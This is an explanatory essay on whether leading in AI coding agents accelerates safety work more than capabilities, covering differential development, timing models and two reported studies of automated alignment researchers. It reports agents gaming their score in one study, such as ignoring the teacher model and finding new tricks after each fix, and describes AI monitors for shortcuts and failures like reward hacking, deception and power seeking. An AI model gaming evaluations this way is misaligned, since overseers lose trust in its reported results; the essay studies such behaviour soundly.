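# Leading in AI coding and research skill as a way to speed up safety work

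## The argument and the ideas behind it

An AI developer that worries about the dangers of advanced AI has to decide what its systems should be best at, and coding is an attractive but awkward choice. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, so the best coding system is also the best tool for building stronger AI. Defenders of building it say that it will also speed up safety work, and that this work needs the help badly enough to justify the risk. Critics answer that it will speed up the dangerous work at least as much.

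### Terms

A developer has a domain lead when its system is the best in one category of skill, whether or not it is the best overall. If one company's system fixes bugs more reliably than any rival's but writes worse essays, that company has a domain lead in coding. A closely related idea is agentic research skill, an AI system's ability to plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps with little human help. Developers call a system that works this way an agent. A coding agent given a bug report will search the program, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail.

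Such a tool could speed up three kinds of work. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One example is testing whether a model still behaves well when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Security work finds and fixes software flaws and protects systems, including AI models, from theft and attack. An engineer might close a hole that would let an intruder copy a company's model. "Safety work" here means alignment research and security work.

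Capabilities and alignment work are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models better behaved and also much easier to sell. Researchers still argue over whether it was safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy by the company that makes the Claude models, argues that it was, because later alignment techniques could not have existed without it. One would expect Anthropic to take that side, but it may well be right. Still, anyone who tries to add up how much a coding system has done for safety has to decide whether to count work of this kind, and that choice can change the total a good deal.

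Uplift is how many times faster a kind of work goes with AI help. If an experiment takes a researcher ten days alone and five with an agent, the uplift is 2. Uplift may differ between capabilities research, alignment research and security work, and most of the disagreement is about how it differs.

### Differential development

The principle behind the defence predates the present AI industry. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get broken, and a single breach could end humanity if it involved destructive machines that copy themselves in the natural environment. He argued that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies",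 above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He called this policy differential technological development, or differential development.

The recommendation is to speed up protective work and slow dangerous work, but the case for a coding lead uses only the first half. A developer that builds the best coding system may accelerate protective work, but it does nothing to slow the dangerous work and probably speeds that up too. Bostrom wrote that developments that advance offence and defence equally are "neutral" for security unless responsible countries make them, in which case they widen those countries' advantage over potential enemies. This exception, applied to companies, is the core of the coding argument. If a tool speeds up safety and capabilities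 work alike, its value for safety depends on who holds it and what they do with it. The analogy is loose, though, because a country that pulls ahead of its enemies is safer from them, while a company that pulls ahead of its rivals still has to make its own systems safe.

Bostrom went further in the same pages and listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that its dangers would have to be faced sooner or later, and that having it early would help against other threats, for instance by shortening the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Two decades later, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, called the point about nanotechnology "not obvious at all", because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped offence more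 than defence. He suspected that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development, though he found it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection would prove essential. The coding argument has the same structure on a smaller scale, since it favours building a powerful general tool early to speed up protection, and Nielsen's objection applies to it unchanged.

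Two decades after Bostrom's paper, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), by a group largely from Oxford, restated the principle for people who set research policy. The group started from climate change, where governments have deliberately brought low-emission technologies forward, and proposed doing the same for other risks. Technologies that raise a risk would be delayed or halted, and those that lower it would be advanced, which may be defensive technologies, safety technologies or safer substitutes. This requires people to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and the group found both "sometimes viable". The claim became more modest with revision. An earlier text of the paper proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation, the revised abstract offers one lens among others, and the peer-reviewed version,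 *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name.

A coding system fits none of the three protective categories, but it is an input to all of them and to the technologies that raise risk. This makes the first condition hard to meet, because the system's effect on the balance depends on what thousands of users build with it. Nielsen found the same problem in cases that look much simpler. A shield against long-range missiles seems defensive, but many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, and others call them obviously offensive. Nielsen advised regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work counts as differential development, and getting those evaluations from independent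 and varied sources. Such sources are scarce for coding systems, since much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

### The five steps

Laid out in full, the case for a coding lead needs five claims.

1. Safety work is short of skilled labour.
2. Coding and research agents can supply that labour.
3. The gain to safety work is at least as large as the gain to capabilities research.
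4. The developer will spend the gain on safety.
5. Being ahead, and not merely having access to a good system, is what secures the gain.

This argument is a reconstruction. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several of its premises, but the documents discussed below do not combine them into a defence of leading in coding, and a company might defend its choice differently.

The first claim would fail if alignment research were limited by something other than the number of researchers, such as good ideas, computing power or reliable ways of judging results. A thousand extra researchers would then help less than their number suggests. The second claim can be tested by experiment. The third is a comparison, so evidence about safety work alone cannot settle it. A study in which agents make an alignment researcher three times as fast is weak evidence for it until someone has measured the same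 agents on capabilities research.

The fourth claim is about what developers do with faster research. A company can profit from using it for either safety or capabilities, but capabilities work usually has the more obvious buyer. In principle, a developer can make up a shortfall at the third step by giving safety teams more agents and computing power than an even split would. But this only affects the company's own research. If the company also sells the coding system, its customers include people building their own AI, who have made no promise about how they will use the gain.

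Only the fifth claim is about having a lead. The first four, if true, are reasons to *use* the best coding system, which a safety-minded group could do by paying whoever sells it. The argument for *building* the best one also needs a benefit that only the leading developer gets, such as earlier access, the freedom to change the model, or influence over rivals. Defences of a coding lead can omit this step without readers noticing, because the benefits they describe are real, even though a subscription would provide some of them too.

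### Where the premises come from

The second step has the longest public history. In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The term comes from the software industry, where it means the smallest version of a product worth releasing. Leike suggested that researchers could aim for a system just good enough to help find better alignment techniques, and let it do more of the work from there, instead of solving alignment once and for all. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that he expected this to work because judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research, so a human may be able to tell whether a technique is good without having been able to invent it. Whether that holds for the parts of alignment research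 that matter most is one of the main points in dispute.

Part of the fifth step comes from Anthropic's *Core views*, published in March 2023. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to work on "frontier" models, the most capable in existence, because some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It added that some safety methods work only on large models and that researchers need to see how the methods behave as models grow. It acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since safety-motivated research might itself accelerate dangerous technology, and said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research for that reason. It also reported that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then released it once the gap to publicly available systems had narrowed. By its own account, Anthropic used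 its advantage the way the fourth step requires.

The same document's discussion of coding models suggests the opposite. Anthropic mentioned them as an early sign of a feedback loop in which AI makes AI researchers more productive, and so as a reason to expect a fast and possibly disruptive transition. In that passage, coding models speed up AI in general. The document also states an aim to "differentially accelerate" safety work, but the passage does not connect coding models to that aim.

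OpenAI came closest to putting a number on the fourth step. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then running it at vast scale. "Automated alignment researcher" has since become the usual name for an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments on its own. The team planned to develop a training method that would still work on tasks too hard for people to judge, check the resulting model for bad behaviour, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", an amount that would become a smaller share of its total with every later purchase. The announcement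 is evidence only of what OpenAI intended, and doesn't establish how much computing power the team would actually receive.

*The Checklist*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman on what success at AI safety would involve, comes closest to stating the fifth step in full. Bowman wrote that Anthropic's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, so staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority" for the first phase, subject to possibly very demanding safety constraints. Staying close to the frontier is a weaker condition than being ahead of it, and Bowman meant the frontier in general, not coding in particular.

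More recent Anthropic documents add to the second step and leave the third open. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals as of May 2026, Anthropic planned to use AI to test its own safeguards, investigate attacks and monitor its internal development for signs of sabotage or theft. It also considered it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI itself. The roadmap therefore forecasts both effects. Three years after *Core views*, Anthropic still treated their relative size as an open question. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a report on agents doing alignment experiments, opened by asking whether models can give alignment researchers the same kind of uplift they already give to AI development.

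### Two feedback loops

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a framework that shows how these premises fit together. He imagines a single developer with a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, the level of capability it knows how to make safe. To stay safe, the developer must keep the frontier below the top of the safety range at every stage, up to superintelligence.

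A feedback loop drives each quantity. In the capability loop, also called recursive self-improvement, better AI does more of the work of building the next AI, so the frontier rises faster and faster. In the safety loop, better AI does more of the work that extends the safety range. Alignment research is central to this work, which also includes measuring risk, coordinating between institutions and governing the technology. If the capability loop runs on very large amounts of fast machine labour while safety work still depends on a small number of people, the developer must either severely restrain the frontier or hope that alignment turns out to be easy. This is why Carlsmith puts so much weight on automating alignment research. He regards whether anyone can do this safely as the key open problem.

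Carlsmith's condition for success is that the safety loop either outpaces the capability loop or restrains it. The five steps rely on the safety loop being faster and include no plan for the case in which it lags. In that case, Carlsmith would have the developer stop raising the frontier until the safety range has caught up. Timing also matters. If agents become good at capabilities research a year before they become good at alignment research, the frontier can leave the safety range during that year, even if the safety loop would later have been faster. Carlsmith lists this among the ways to fail, along with giving a capable automated researcher too little computing power, staff or money.

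He calls the model a toy, and its most important simplification for the coding argument is that it has only one developer. Without rivals there can be no lead, so the model doesn't support the fifth step. It does show what a lead might be for. A developer well ahead of its competitors could pause for some months and still be in front, while one level with them would fall behind. That is a reason to want some kind of lead, but only if the developer is willing to use it up.

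## How much faster safety work would have to go

People who defend leading in AI coding claim that the tools speed up safety work at least as much as they speed up capabilities research. Whether that is enough depends on how far behind safety work starts. A simple mathematical model can make this precise, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

### The timing condition

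Suppose that at today's pace safety researchers would need *A* years to learn how to control some dangerous kind of AI, and capabilities researchers would need *C* years to build it. AI help then makes safety work go *a* times as fast and capabilities research *c* times as fast. Safety researchers finish after *A*/*a* years, and the dangerous system arrives after *C*/*c* years. Safety is ready in time only if

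*a*/*c* ≥ *A*/*C*

If, at current speeds, safety work needs 8 years and the dangerous system is 5 years away, AI must speed up safety work at least 1.6 times as much as capabilities research for the safety work to finish in time. A coding agent that made safety researchers three times as fast would be enough if it made capabilities researchers 1.8 times as fast, but not if it made them twice as fast.

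Speeding up safety work and capabilities research by the same factor does not change which finishes first. If both go four times as fast, safety work that would have taken 8 years takes 2, and a dangerous system that was 5 years away arrives in 1.25. So safety work that starts out behind has to speed up more than capabilities research to be ready in time, while safety work that starts out ahead can speed up less. If safety work needed only 4 years and the dangerous system were still 5 years away, safety work would be ready just in time with an uplift 20% smaller than that of capabilities research.

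Much therefore depends on *A*, and researchers disagree about what would count as finishing. Someone who thinks present methods nearly suffice will put *A* at a few years, while someone who thinks alignment needs a theory that doesn't exist yet may put it at decades. The two could agree on every measurement of how coding agents affect research and still reach opposite conclusions about the value of a coding lead.

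Equal uplifts also leave less calendar time. In the example, the world has 15 months to prepare instead of five years, and AI help does little to speed up a legislature, a treaty negotiation or a study of how people use a system over several years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, raised the same problem about economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe and good for people. Yudkowsky suspected that growth was bad news because it would bring unfriendly AI sooner.

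In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai gave a numerical example. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of research and friendly AI 2,000, and that the world does 10 units a year of the former and 1 of the latter. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of research grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, the world has done only 100 of the 2,000 units of friendly AI research by then. Growth removes about 65 years in which something else might have changed the odds, without changing which kind of AI comes first or how much safety work is done before it. Dai doubted that greater wealth would raise the chance of such a change enough to make up for the lost time.

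Losing calendar time can also help, though. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that faster economic growth would not make wars proportionally more frequent, so fewer would happen before any given technological milestone. He also expected a more productive world to be better educated and to make better decisions about AI. Yudkowsky replied that the world would have less time to develop deep theory before each decision. They did not settle the matter, partly because they disagreed about how abruptly a single AI could improve itself. Losing time looks worse for AI in particular than for growth in general, since many of the relevant laws and institutions are new or do not exist yet.

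Equal uplifts do have the benefit of making safety work less late. In the example, a fourfold uplift on both sides makes it nine months late instead of three years. A developer or government that wanted to hold back the dangerous system until safety work caught up would then need a pause of only nine months, which seems much easier to agree to. This may be the best argument for a tool that helps both sides equally, but it assumes that AI help can shorten all of the safety work.

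### Work that does not compress

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its theoretical work on AI safety, denied this in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment more. In his toy example, aligning an AI with general human-level ability takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra people cannot shorten. If such an AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers get all 900 of the parallel person-years done in exchange, because 24 years is too short to finish the chains.

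Soares's example of parallel work is studying how an existing AI thinks, which a very large number of people could do at once. His examples of serial work are developing theories of minds and searching for the right concepts. He thought that in the worst case, a field has to train a new generation of researchers on a half-right theory before any of them can see the problem in a new way.

Serial work makes the timing condition much harder to meet. If 2 of the 8 years of safety work are serial, AI help shortens only the other 6. Safety work then takes 2 + 6/*a* years, which must fit into the 5/*c* years before the dangerous system arrives.

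| Uplift to capabilities research (*c*) | Years until the dangerous system | Uplift safety work needs if all of it compresses | Uplift the other 6 years need if 2 are serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 72 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 4 | impossible |

If capabilities research goes twice as fast, the serial work takes 2 of the 2.5 years available, so AI help must compress the other six years of work into six months. If capabilities research goes 2.5 times as fast, the serial work fills all the available time, and no value of *a* is high enough. The serial work also removes most of the benefit of equal uplifts. A fourfold uplift on both sides leaves safety two and a quarter years late, and even an unlimited one would leave it two years late.

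These results depend on safety work having a longer serial part than capabilities research. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that it does, because friendly AI needs more mathematics and insight, while developers can "cobble together lots of pieces" to build unfriendly AI. His guess is plausible, but people have done surprisingly little to check it. In 2020 someone who found the idea intuitive asked for an article setting it out, in a forum post titled *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*. People replied with Yudkowsky's post and, for the opposite view, an interview with Christiano on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

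Capabilities research certainly includes some serial work. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, compares research with factory production in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can at least double its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. Doubling the number of researchers gives no such guarantee, since a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Experiments also have what Epoch AI calls serial depth, which more chips cannot remove.

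Suppose 1 of the 5 years of capabilities work is also serial. The dangerous system now arrives after 1 + 4/*c* years. At *c* = 2, the uplift that the compressible safety work needs falls from 12 to 6, and safety work can in principle finish in time as long as *c* stays below 4. If capabilities research has two serial years, just like safety work, then safety work can in principle finish in time at any *c*, provided the rest of it gets at least twice the uplift of the rest of the capabilities work. So Soares's argument depends on serial safety work taking longer than whatever serial work stands between developers and the dangerous system. He may be right that it does, especially if developers can build that system by scaling up existing methods.

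One commenter under Soares's post pointed out that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are among the most serial kinds of human work. Engineering is much more parallel, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Another commenter answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large teams will become useful once someone has worked that out. How serial alignment research seems therefore depends on what one thinks it involves. If patching and testing each new model is enough, the serial part is short.

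The most direct objection to Soares is that although alignment needs serial labour, people don't have to do it. By the time the work is urgent, AI systems may be doing most alignment research, and there may be a huge number of them. Soares anticipated a version of this objection from a capabilities researcher, who concedes that few calendar years will remain once dangerous AI is close. The researcher expects those years to contain far more researcher-years, because the best minds will have joined in. Soares replied that this only works if alignment needs little serial labour.

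His reply works against adding more people, or a million AI copies that each think at human speed, but not against AI that thinks faster. If an AI does each step in a tenth of the time, a 25-year chain of steps takes two and a half years. Katja Grace made a related point against Yudkowsky in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), arguing that economic progress should make work less parallel, which helps projects that parallelise badly. That makes sense if progress mostly lets each worker do more, since the same work then needs fewer workers side by side. A coding agent can shorten each step of an experiment or let a researcher run twenty experiments at once, but only the shorter steps speed up a serial chain.

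Even fast AI labour may not make up for lost years of human research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two ways of combining them. In the additive model, AI output adds to what people have done, so human research done today is a minor contribution. In the multiplicative model, AI labour multiplies what people already understand, because they have to choose the questions and judge the answers. The difference matters for Soares's argument. Suppose researchers could have had eight years to build up their understanding but get only six because someone sped up AI. If AI then adds the equivalent of 100 years of work, the total falls from 108 to 106, a loss of about 2%. If AI multiplies understanding by ten, the total falls from 80 to 60, a loss of a quarter.

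Some alignment researchers also think later years are worth more than early ones, because safety researchers will have better systems to study and more people will take the danger seriously. They add that speeding AI up now uses up some of the progress that would otherwise have come later, so a one-year speedup might bring the dangerous point forward by only six months. People would then lose a year of early work and gain half a year near the end, which would balance out if a late year is worth two early ones. A late year probably is worth more for people who test real systems, but the case is much weaker for the theoretical work Soares had in mind, which doesn't need the systems to exist.

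### Why one tool gives two different uplifts

A coding agent speeds up some of the tasks in a job and leaves others alone, and serial work is an extreme case of the tasks it leaves alone. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's name is attached to because of his work on the limits of parallel computers, gives the overall result. If AI help makes a share *f* of the work go *k* times as fast, then

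uplift = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

As a tool gets faster, the share of the work it doesn't speed up, 1 − *f*, soon takes up most of the remaining time. If a tool makes half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if it makes that half instantaneous, the job goes only twice as fast.

The same tool can therefore speed up two jobs by very different amounts. Suppose it makes coding and running experiments ten times as fast, and these tasks make up 70% of capabilities research but only 40% of safety work, because safety researchers spend more of their time deciding what to test and what a result means. Alternatively, suppose capabilities researchers spend half their time waiting for large training runs, which a coding agent can't speed up, while safety researchers work on small models and spend 80% of their time on tasks the agent speeds up. If, without the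 tool, the safety work would take 8 years and the dangerous system would be 5 years away, the two cases come out as follows.

| | Safety work is mostly judgement | Capabilities research mostly waits for computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Share sped up, capabilities | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share sped up, safety | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Uplift, capabilities (*c*) | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Uplift, safety (*a*) | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Ratio *a*/*c* (1.6 needed) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
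| Dangerous system arrives | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| Safety work finishes | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

The same tool makes a bad position worse in the left-hand column and lets safety work finish more than six months early in the right-hand column. People who expect agents to help safety usually have something like the right-hand column in mind. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the underlying claim that computing power, more than labour, limits capabilities research.

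A stronger tool would not raise the ratio in the left-hand column. Even if AI did its share of both jobs instantly, capabilities research would go 3.3 times as fast and safety work 1.7 times as fast, so the ratio would fall slightly, to 0.5. Widening the range of safety tasks that AI can do helps much more. With capabilities at 70% and *k* at 10, AI would have to speed up about 85% of safety work to reach the ratio of 1.6. With capabilities at 50%, it would have to speed up about 73%. Those are high shares for any kind of research. They also suggest that a developer who wants to help safety should focus more on extending its agent to the parts of safety work it cannot yet do than on making it faster at what it already does.

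The share of the work that tools speed up can change quickly, even within a single project. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher described work on breaking a neural network into parts that people can understand. The team spent most of its time testing variants of a training method on toy models. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tooling, with no smarter models, could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year before. Two months later the team had moved to real models, where runs took longer and the results were harder to read, and the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. If the tools make their share of the work ten times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that this share fell from between 74% and 89% to between 37% and 56%. These are one person's forecasts, not measurements, but they show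 that an estimate based on toy models can soon be far too high for the same project.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but when one task becomes faster they do more of it. A safety researcher with fast agents might run fifty experiments where she once thought hard and ran five. The true uplift is higher than the formula gives if the extra experiments partly replace the thinking, but not if they mostly produce results she has no time to read. The same applies to capabilities researchers, though they usually have a clear score to sort the results by.

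### When the ratio changes along the way

The calculations so far treat *a* and *c* as constants, but AI help will improve as AI does. An essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt considers how this affects the "safety tax", the amount people need to invest in safety to stay safe. This amount changes as a technology becomes more powerful. Whether people invest enough depends on their capacity for capabilities work, their capacity for safety work and their ability to get one another to keep a safe ratio between the two. Most technologies have little effect on these abilities. Better solar power, for example, doesn't make anyone much better at research or at signing treaties. AI might do both, so each generation of systems could change how hard it is to make the next one safe. The tax rises if developers get good at automating capabilities research before safety research, and falls if safety research comes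 first.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. He thinks it is low for systems about as capable as people, because such a system would struggle to build power of its own, and laboratories can check whether it is secretly steering them. He expects it to be low again much later, once researchers know how to build minds that mostly do safe thinking and need little monitoring. Between those stages, AI may be far better than people at some kinds of research but not others. Before then, automation advances at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. Afterwards, developers can probably automate whatever they like, and progress depends largely on where they put their computing power.

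Cotton-Barratt expects capabilities research to pull ahead of safety research during the middle period, mainly because good measures of progress are easier to design for capabilities. The reverse is possible, and he says he is not very confident in the whole picture, which concerns systems that don't exist yet. If he is right, the ratio *a*/*c* has to be high enough during that period, not just on average over the decade. A lead in coding today would then help safety mainly through what carries over, such as better methods, trained people and tools that still work on later models. If little carries over, the developer will have brought the hardest period closer with little benefit to safety.

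The period in which AI help is both strong and still useful may also be short. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* argues that AI will probably become useful for alignment at about the same time it becomes good at capabilities research, and that little time may remain once it speeds up alignment work by more than a factor of three. Carlsmith is slightly more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He notes that difficulty judging an AI's work can hold back capabilities research too, and that developers who want to automate any kind of science have reason to solve this problem. But he adds that the solution could arrive after most of the time for alignment research has passed.

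One commenter under Soares's post suggested a way around this called "alignment escape velocity". As with Leike's minimal viable product, AI that is aligned well enough would help researchers find better methods, but they would need those methods before anyone built the next generation. This replaces the single deadline in the model with a series of smaller ones. Each is easier to meet, and the serial work of a grand theory might never be necessary, but missing one deadline may be enough to make the approach fail. The commenter thought that in practice this would probably require coordination to avoid building anything more powerful than people know how to align.

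The original example shows how a delay in safety uplift can leave safety work unfinished when a dangerous system arrives. Suppose capabilities research goes four times as fast from the start, while safety work goes only 1.5 times as fast for 18 months and then ten times as fast. The dangerous system arrives after 15 months, three months before the tenfold uplift, when safety researchers have done less than 2 of their 8 years of work. The researchers would finish if the developer held the system back for ten months.

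## What AI agents have done in alignment research

The timing condition depends on how much AI can speed up safety work, and the most direct evidence comes from two studies that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. Both came from its fellows programme, which pays outside researchers to work on safety with the company's staff. In each, teams of Claude agents spent days on alignment problems with a numerical score and outscored the human researchers in the comparison. Neither study measured how much the agents sped up the work, because nobody timed how long people would have needed to match them. Anthropic also sells the models whose research skill it was reporting on.

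### A strong student with a weak teacher

If models become much more capable than people, their trainers will have to supervise work they can't reliably judge. Researchers can't study that situation directly yet, so they use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the larger model learns from the labels. The larger model may copy the mistakes, but ideally it uses what it already knows to avoid them. Researchers call this problem weak-to-strong supervision.

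In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on it. One of the authors was Jan Leike, who had proposed using AI to find alignment techniques four years earlier. They scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half of the gap.

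The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Both are free to download and small enough to train in less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap.

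The researchers then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could post findings to a shared forum and copy the others' code. The sandboxes contained no correct labels, so the agents sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. Each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for examining the model's internals or giving some training examples more weight, and then chose its own experiments. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick, small test of an idea before committing to full training.

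After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents had a method that recovered 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Most of the successful methods were simple, and several came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One, which recovered 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the student already grouped similar examples. Another, which recovered 0.78, estimated where the teacher tended to go wrong and corrected the labels using the student's predictions.

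The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose a method and so inflates the winner's score. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not foreseen the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

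As a fairer test, the researchers applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding data that the agents had not optimised for, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. The agents' methods can therefore work on new data, but how well they work depends on the method and the subject.

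The gain disappeared when the researchers tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method that recovered 0.78, so the most effective method may never have been tested on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they got from the model was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting its judgment. They also accept that the methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

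The agents did only part of the project. People chose the problem, built the data sets, tried to close off shortcuts and checked the results, and the paper doesn't report how long this took. Under Amdahl's law, the share of time taken by human work limits how much faster the whole project could go. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

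They also suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but their own experiment gives some reason for doubt. When the nine agents started without different directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and finished at just under three times the human score, compared with more than four times when given different directions. A thousand agents would presumably need a thousand useful starting points, or some other way to keep their ideas different.

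### Ten known failures

The April problem stood in for a future one. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten failures that existing models already show. The agents changed each model's post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

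The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the revision, the authors dropped "reliably" and narrowed the claim to well-characterised failures, which in practice means failures people already know how to measure. They also changed "preserving" general ability to "largely" preserving it, and added to the abstract that the human researchers had only one attempt. The main results stayed the same.

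For each failure, the agents repeated the following loop.

1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods, with instructions for reproducing each one. This happens once, at the start.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the current rankings, picks an idea and describes it in a short paper. The system freezes the paper before the agent sees any results, so the agent can't change its reasoning afterwards.
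3. One AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying the answers of a stronger model. Another rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI.
5. A separate program scores the result, checks that the model has kept its general abilities, and posts the score where all five agents can see it.
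6. The agent starts again with its notes, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

A method's score is the share of the "headroom" it closes, meaning how far it moves the model from its original score towards a perfect one. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 80% of the headroom on one and 20% on the other would give a score of 40%. A method gets zero if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved, so an agent can't do well by improving only the easy ones. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom.

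| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the way people measure success instead of doing what they want | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it believes to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
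| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to what the user believes | 26% |

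For each failure, the researchers kept the data for one further benchmark under a separate account that the agents had no permission to read. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden test. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. That is a better result than April's, though the original models had at most seven billion parameters and even the larger ones were far smaller than the models companies sell.

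Much of this success seems to depend on the benchmarks. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark but only 2% on a second benchmark for the same failure, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). People had to build several good tests of the same behaviour before the agents could find a fix that worked in general, and the agents have no score to improve when nobody has learned to measure a failure.

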